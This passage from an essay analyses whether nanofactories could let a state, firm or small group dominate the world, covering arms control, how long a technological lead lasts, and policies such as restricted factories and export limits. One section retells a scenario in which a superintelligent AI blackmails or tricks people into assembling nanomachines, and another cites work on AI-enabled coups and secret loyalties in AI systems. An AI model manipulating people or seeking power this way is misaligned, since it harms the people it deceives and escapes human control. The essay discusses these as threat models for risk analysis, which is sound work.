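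Dispersal is safer because it protects a country's ability to retaliate without directly preventing the other side from retaliating. Spreading missiles, factories and command posts over many hidden sites gives an attacker more to find. Gubrud thought distant space settlements might eventually be out of reach of a first strike, but he expected that an attempt to claim territory there would start a war long before then.

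#### Arms control

Inspectors would struggle to find every small nanofactory. Gubrud proposed that they look for huge arsenals and the facilities needed to produce them, because he considered the quantity of weapons the most threatening part of the arms race. The energy figures partly support him. At 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a plant making a million tonnes of weapons in a day would need about 8,000 gigawatts, more than twice the world's average electricity output. A plant making a thousand tonnes over several months would be much easier to hide. Gubrud wanted countries to agree on monitoring while they were still at peace because, he argued, a weak agreement would collapse in a crisis. He also called for a ban on weapons in space.

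His advice on nuclear weapons was harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He wanted countries to finish nuclear disarmament, but he also thought that large nuclear arsenals could delay when a nanotechnology power could attack safely. Disarming without losing that protection would require the trust and inspections to come first.

Altmann proposed more specific rules for ordinary nanotechnology, and several would also apply to the products of a nanofactory. He wanted to ban scattered sensors smaller than a few centimetres and, with rare exceptions, mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres. He also wanted to ban armed autonomous systems or, if that failed, to require a human decision before they used their weapons. He expected that prevention would eventually require very intrusive inspections and international criminal law. Howard's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*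 (2002) proposed an "Inner Space Treaty" modelled on the Outer Space Treaty, but Altmann found the idea "not very convincing".

One practical advantage of limits on size is that an inspector who finds a banned machine doesn't need to prove what its owner meant to do with it. But small drones are already useful to armies and farmers, and governments rarely give up a weapon they think their rivals will keep.

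### A state, a firm or fifty people

A nuclear-armed state would be best placed to use a nanofactory for conquest. Its existing weapons would deter others from destroying the factory while it grew, and it would already have land, power stations, an army and citizens who mostly accept its right to govern. Its main weakness is that other states know where its cities are and could retaliate against them. Its own politics might also stop it. Gubrud thought leaders of a democracy would probably refuse to start an unprovoked war, even against a large country that had no nuclear weapons left.

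A state without nuclear weapons would be more exposed at first. Gubrud imagined that a country such as Japan might build shelters for its whole population purely for defense, and that nuclear powers would then feel they had to do the same.

A firm would have to overcome its own government before it could threaten any other, and that government would probably seize the factory before the firm had an army. The firm's employees, hired to make products, would have little reason to fight for it. The state would also end up in control if the firm worked with it. A firm in a weak or friendly country would have more freedom, but its host might not be able to protect it from foreign bombers.

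A few dozen people have no army and no accepted right to govern, but they could hide, and nuclear deterrence works poorly against people whose location is unknown or who live in somebody else's city. Another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* suggests that terrorists with nuclear weapons might win concessions from states, such as the withdrawal of troops, just by proving that they had a bomb hidden somewhere. But this assumes that the group is hard to retaliate against and can show convincingly that it has more weapons. Such a threat could also unite governments against the group.

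Hiding is much less useful to people who want to govern, because they have to give orders, collect taxes, appoint officials and punish those who disobey. Doing this openly would expose them to attack by other states. They could instead work secretly through an existing government, but they would then have to trust many outsiders. A small group would therefore have to defeat or control at least one state before it could safely come out of hiding.

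### Destroying is easier than ruling

Phoenix and Treder thought that a briefcase full of small weapons might kill a large share of the people in a stadium. Such an attack wouldn't give the attackers control of a country, and even a complete military victory may not. American forces toppled Iraq's government in about three weeks in 2003 and then fought insurgents for years.

Small groups have sometimes conquered much larger societies. Hernán Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards at the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, but tens of thousands of local allies fought beside them. The owners of a nanofactory might also find allies by offering wealth or protection, but they would then depend on those allies, who might want nanofactories of their own.

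The alternative is to use machines. In the same book, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a standard list of the features of totalitarian rule, including a ruling party, police terror, and control of communications, the armed forces and the economy. This has always taken a great many people. Phoenix and Treder expected robots to be able to occupy territory, and cheap sensors could let a government track everyone's movements. By the planners' rule of 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling the whole world would take about 160 million robots. If each weighed 50 kilograms, making them would use roughly 5% of the electricity the world generates in a year.

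The owners of a mature factory would face bigger obstacles than production. The robots would need software that could police a crowded city and tell rebels from shoppers, and they would have to stay under the owners' control when skilled opponents tried to hijack them. The owners would also have to disarm the nuclear powers before or while the robots took over.

Many groups might also gain the power to destroy before any one of them could rule the others. Phoenix and Treder feared that many countries, companies and even individuals could eventually become able to kill everyone who lacked special protection. Any of them might then cause a catastrophe, but none could rule the rest without first disarming them.

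## Would the first builders stay ahead, and could others be kept out?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares how long a leader's advantage lasts with how long the leader needs to turn it into dominance. The book is about AI, but the comparison also works for a factory that can copy itself. Bostrom's examples include China's secret of making silk, which it kept for more than two thousand years, and the United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted 49 months.

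Bostrom calls the climb from human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI a "takeoff". If it lasted days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second one started. If it lasted decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, and if it lasted months or a few years, either could happen. To see how long leads usually last, Bostrom looked at six weapons and space technologies that both superpowers wanted. The second country lagged by as little as a month, for putting a person in space, and as much as about five years, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

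Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and one project is six months ahead. Progress is fairly slow for the first nine months, then very fast for the last three, once the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches its fast phase. Nanotechnology could follow the same pattern, with years of slow laboratory work and then rapid growth once a device can copy itself, so two laboratories that had looked level for a decade might be very unequal a few months later.

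Followers can narrow the gap by reading papers, hiring the leader's staff or stealing designs. Bostrom thinks this gets harder if they fall too far behind, just as a racing cyclist who drops back loses the shelter of the riders in front. That is plausible for a technology that takes years to learn to use, but less so for a self-copying factory, because a rival who obtained one could make more without understanding how it works.

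### A six-month lead at two speeds

Suppose two groups build identical one-kilogram nanofactories six months apart, and each factory grows at a steady rate.

| Doubling time | Leader's factory when the rival starts | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 67,000 tonnes | 67 million to 1 |
| Six months | 2 kilograms | 2 to 1 |

The scenario in the first row would be hard to hide because, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the leader would use about 5.5 gigawatts during the last week, the output of five or six large nuclear reactors.

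Growth can't continue forever, so suppose that both groups stop at a million tonnes. The rival reaches that size six months after the leader, whatever the doubling time. But if capacity doubles weekly, the rival has less than 1% of the leader's capacity for the first 19 weeks of those six months. If it doubles every six months, the rival has half the leader's capacity on the day the leader stops growing, about 15 years after the leader started.

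Even if it grew very fast, the leader would therefore have overwhelming superiority at full size for only four or five months. Physically testing a complicated weapon could take longer than that, so the leader would need to have designed and tested most of its weapons in advance.

A small group also starts far behind the rest of the world. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, participants considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this rise would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement was too strict, because a group might only need to overpower the main armies.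 A 10,000-fold rise is about 13 doublings, which would take three months if productivity doubled every week but more than six years if it doubled every six months.

Some researchers think that even a two-to-one advantage in output could be decisive. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why a country with twice its rival's output might have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. (Forethought researches the effects of advanced AI.) Their reasoning makes sense if the extra output comes from invention, as much of the growth in rich countries has. But a factory that copies itself doubles its output without inventing anything, so its owners would just have twice as many of the same machines.

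Rivals could also join forces. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Impacts, 2019) describes, in order to dispute it, the view that trade and theft spread new technology, no single project can out-invent the rest of the world, and coalitions form against whoever is in front. The argument about coalitions is strong if growth is slow. If capacity doubles every six months, five followers who each started six months late would together have two and a half times the leader's capacity. If it doubles every week, they would together have about one 13-millionth of the leader's capacity.

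### Secret programmes, hobbyists and a Canadian company

In 2014, Chris Phoenix described to GiveWell two ways molecular manufacturing might arrive. The first was a secret government programme like the Manhattan Project, which he thought might take as little as ten years. The programme could develop several components at once and design products before the factory was ready. Phoenix thought outsiders might get no warning, because the programme could hire ordinary chemists and physicists instead of famous ones whose absence people would notice.

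The second was a loose community of academics and hobbyists who developed the technology in public. Phoenix guessed that a well-planned project could build objects about a micrometre across within five years, but that a nanofactory would need far more money and coordination. He reversed an earlier view and thought this path was safer, because it would be gradual, have no military component and make it less likely that one country would get far ahead.

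A state would gain a large advantage by employing thousands of engineers to prepare designs while its chemists were still working on the first device.

Events since then fit neither description. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* reports that the effort that became CBN Nano Technologies had its second employee by 2009. So a private company was already at work when Phoenix estimated that, assuming there was no secret project, the world was spending about $1 million a year on the subject.

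The Canadian government later announced C$40 million for CBN, which it said aimed to be the first in the world to commercialise manufacturing at the atomic level (*Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*, 2019). Henderson reported that the money was part of a five-year, C$220 million project, an average of C$44 million a year (*Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, 2019). According to Next Big Future, the first intended products were security features for hard-to-forge documents.

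CBN has also published its results and applied for patents. Future Timeline (2026) quotes CBN's researchers calling the placement of carbon "a foundational capability for programmable atomically precise fabrication". Yet a project can go unnoticed for years even if nobody is hiding it. The physicist who called the field fairly dead in 2023 did so four years after the government's press release.

Patents help rivals follow. An inventor normally has to describe an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months. Other laboratories can learn a great deal about CBN's methods from its patents, though they would still need the practical skill to make the tools and run the microscopes. A patent may stop a competing company from selling a product but is unlikely to stop a foreign government that wants weapons.

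CBN's work might not stay public if it came close to producing a self-copying device. Bostrom points out that British government cryptographers had known the two main methods of public-key encryption since the early 1970s and kept them secret, while academics published them in 1976 and 1978. He expects governments to nationalise AI projects that seem close to takeoff, and powerful states to steal or destroy foreign ones, especially if the host country can't deter them. A government that understood what a nanofactory could do would have the same reasons to act. CBN is based in Canada, which has no nuclear weapons of its own but has allies that do.

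### How much could AI speed up the research?

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligent AI could develop nanotechnology very quickly. In a scenario that Bostrom retells, the AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs and emails the corresponding DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, some of which promise delivery in 72 hours. It then pays, blackmails or tricks someone into mixing the contents of the vials. The proteins form a crude machine that works in water and takes instructions, perhaps through sound waves. This machine builds a better one, and so on, until the AI has stiff machines that work without water.

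The first steps are now fairly realistic, because AI programs can already design working enzymes and companies sell made-to-order DNA. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, because the AI would have to find a way to get from soft machines to stiff ones that no one has found yet.

Critics reply that experiments limit how fast this research can go. The physicist who assessed the field in 2023 pointed out that computers can't solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for large groups of atoms, and that good approximations can take weeks. People also have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. An AI with a fully automated laboratory could do without them, but someone would have to build the laboratory first. Another critic guessed that AI would speed up the development of nanotechnology by at most a factor of ten, partly because many experiments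 need the product of an earlier one.

A defender of fast progress answered that people could do physical work for the AI, and that a million superintelligent AIs could do far more research than humanity has so far.

Both sides accept that some experiments would be necessary, but they disagree mainly about how many. If a project needs 500 experiments in a row and each takes two days, it will last at least 1,000 days, however fast anyone thinks. If better theory makes nine-tenths of the experiments unnecessary, it could take 100 days. The evidence so far on whether theory can replace experiments is mixed. Computer-designed enzymes now often work at the first attempt, which supports Yudkowsky. But calculations didn't predict the problems that stopped Philip Moriarty's group from working on diamond, and CBN's researchers couldn't explain nearly half of their failed carbon placements.

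Recent work in mathematics shows how quickly AI can advance when a computer can check the answers. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Their proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. The agents did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. A computer can check a formal proof without any laboratory work, so agents can try an idea, find the mistake and start again.

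Chemists have no equivalent way of checking whether a carbon-placing tool is reliable. At ten minutes per attempt, one microscope can make about 50,000 attempts a year. To show with reasonable confidence that a step fails less than once in a million attempts, researchers would need about three million attempts without a failure. This would take one microscope 57 years, or a hundred microscopes about seven months. Automated systems like the one at Oak Ridge make it more practical to run a hundred at once, but people still have to build the microscopes and prepare the samples.

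AI will therefore probably speed up some parts of the work much more than others. It could design tool molecules, gears and control software quickly, but measuring wear, contamination and rare errors might take much longer. The route through biology may benefit most, because laboratories can test thousands of proteins at once.

### Where Forethought puts nanotechnology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar expected the physical economy to go through three stages. AI would first direct human workers, then robots would build more robots and factories, and atomically precise manufacturing would come last. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss these stages in their podcast.

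Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher with a doctorate in physics, has used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could grow in the robot stage if labour were free. In a Forethought podcast, he gives a doubling time of roughly a year, even with heavy regulation. At that rate, a six-month lead would give an advantage of only about 41%.

If Forethought's order is right, the first nanofactory would probably belong to a state or a very large company that already had an enormous robot industry, rather than to a small group in a workshop. The leader might have defeated its rivals with ordinary robots before anyone built an assembler. A rival could also overtake the leader between stages. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to build advanced AI but win the race to build factories.

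The order isn't certain, because it assumes nanotechnology is harder than building a robot economy. An AI that found an easy path to nanotechnology through protein machines could skip the second stage. But that would work only if such a path exists, while Binder's estimate relies on existing industries.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about how a few people could seize power within a country. It identifies three main dangers: AI workers loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the most capable AI. Exclusive access would be especially useful to people who controlled a nanofactory. They could design weapons without telling human engineers and make them without hiring a workforce, so fewer people would be in a position to object.

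### If many groups had factories

The leader may fail to stay ahead, and nanofactories could then spread to many countries, companies and individuals. This would make it harder for anyone to dominate the world, but it could also make destruction on a global scale easier to cause.

Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from sand and household equipment. Police can't watch everybody, and among billions of people a few will always be willing to use such a weapon.

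The risk of a catastrophic attack grows with the number of owners. Suppose each owner of an unrestricted nanofactory has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it for such an attack. The chance of at least one attack is then about 1% a year with 10,000 owners and about 63% with a million.

Bostrom also describes a different kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful states have strong reasons to use a destructive technology, such as a weapon that makes it safe to attack first. Ben Snodin put grey goo in this category because he thought states might see some advantage in developing extremely dangerous weapons. If he is right, keeping nanofactories away from ordinary people would remove only part of the risk.

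Nanofactories wouldn't necessarily be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A nanofactory can't turn carbon into uranium, so someone who wanted a nuclear bomb would still have to obtain and enrich uranium, though the factory might make the equipment. Small poison-carrying machines are more worrying because they might need only common elements. Somebody would have to design them first, but one person could then send the design file to everyone else.

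Phoenix hoped that people might not use the technology in the worst ways, pointing out that anyone can buy petrol and set it on fire, yet arson hasn't become a major threat to society. But one person can do only limited damage with a can of petrol. A weapon that could kill millions would be a serious threat even if people used it a thousand times less often.

### Factories with a limited range of products

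According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler thought the most effective protection would be to build factories that can make only a narrow range of products, and to widen that range carefully over time. Converting one into a general factory would require tools about as capable as a general factory, so a well-designed restriction would be very difficult to remove by hand.

A restriction of this kind is much stronger than a software lock, because a factory that lacks the machinery to make a certain part can't make it, whatever instructions it receives. A factory that could make anything, but accepts only designs with an approved digital signature, is more useful. However, its safety depends on its code and on the people who hold the signing key. If a key leaked, every factory that accepted it could be used to make weapons.

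Neither method prevents people from misusing approved products. A cheap drone, a camera and a small motor all have peaceful uses, but someone could combine them into a weapon. If the regulator banned them all, the factory would lose much of its value, and people would have more reason to look for an unrestricted one.

Some organisation would also have to make the restricted factories and decide what they can produce, and it would probably keep a general factory for itself. It could refuse designs to political opponents, charge whatever it liked or reserve the best weapons for itself. Other people would find it hard to resist because they would have only restricted factories.

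AI companies already face a similar problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026). This kept the model from many people who might have misused it, and also let one company decide who could use it to prepare their defences.

### A single international programme

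Drexler advised countries to develop the technology through cooperative, open programmes. He worried that too much talk of arms control would make people see it mainly as a weapon, when it could provide clean water, energy and medicine and so remove some of the causes of war. This is a good reason for countries to cooperate, but these benefits wouldn't stop a government from fearing a surprise attack.

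Bostrom thought that a well-funded joint project would have a good chance of finishing first, especially if any competitor had to stay small to avoid detection. Such a project would be hard to start, because a country that expects to win alone has little reason to share, and members might use what they learn to help a secret project at home. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, another ally.

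The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly and put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

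Stalin had identified a real problem, because an agency strong enough to stop every country from building a nanofactory could also impose other decisions on them. If members kept their vetoes, a country that broke the rules could block action against it, but without vetoes, a majority could use the agency against the minority.

### Export limits and inspection

Governments could restrict exports of the special microscopes, tool molecules and software that a nanofactory project needs. This works best when there are few suppliers. The Dutch government has been able to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China because one company makes them all, and this has slowed Chinese chip makers without stopping them. Thousands of laboratories already have scanning probe microscopes, so the custom tools would be easier to restrict.

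Export limits would become much weaker once a factory could copy itself, because a single smuggled factory could replace all the blocked shipments. Drexler thought that states could probably control access to nanofactories with policies like those for nuclear weapons, but that existing policy had no effective way to stop others from developing their own. Export limits also help the countries that impose them stay ahead, so a country they target may see them as preparation for domination and spend more on its own programme.

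Inspection could catch independent projects. Bostrom points out that research is easier to monitor when it needs a lot of physical equipment, and that following the few best-funded projects takes much less effort than preventing all work everywhere. At present, inspectors looking for nanofactory research could learn a lot by following a small number of specialists, their patents and their purchases. A mature factory small enough to fit on a desk would be much harder to find.

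The number of false alarms would rise too. If 100 workshops were hidden among ten million buildings, and a remote sensor wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, inspectors would visit about 10,000 ordinary buildings, or 100 for every real workshop. Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper considers constant surveillance of everyone as a possible answer, but a government could use the same system to find journalists and political opponents. Phoenix feared that one country might force such surveillance on another, or destroy its technological base, to stop it from building nanofactories.

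Countries could make abuse harder by dividing control of assemblers. A treaty might require seven of ten governments to approve each new type of product and let outside inspectors see every approval. No single government could then take over the system, though any seven could still use it against the other three.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a reason why a majority might not take power from the rest of its group. If 60 members of a group of 100 did so, 35 of the 60 could later push out the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could then push out the other 15. Nobody in the original majority can be sure of staying in the final group, so each member has a reason to defend the rules. Bostrom adds that this risk wouldn't restrain an AI system acting as a single agent, so governments that handed the whole programme to one would lose this protection.
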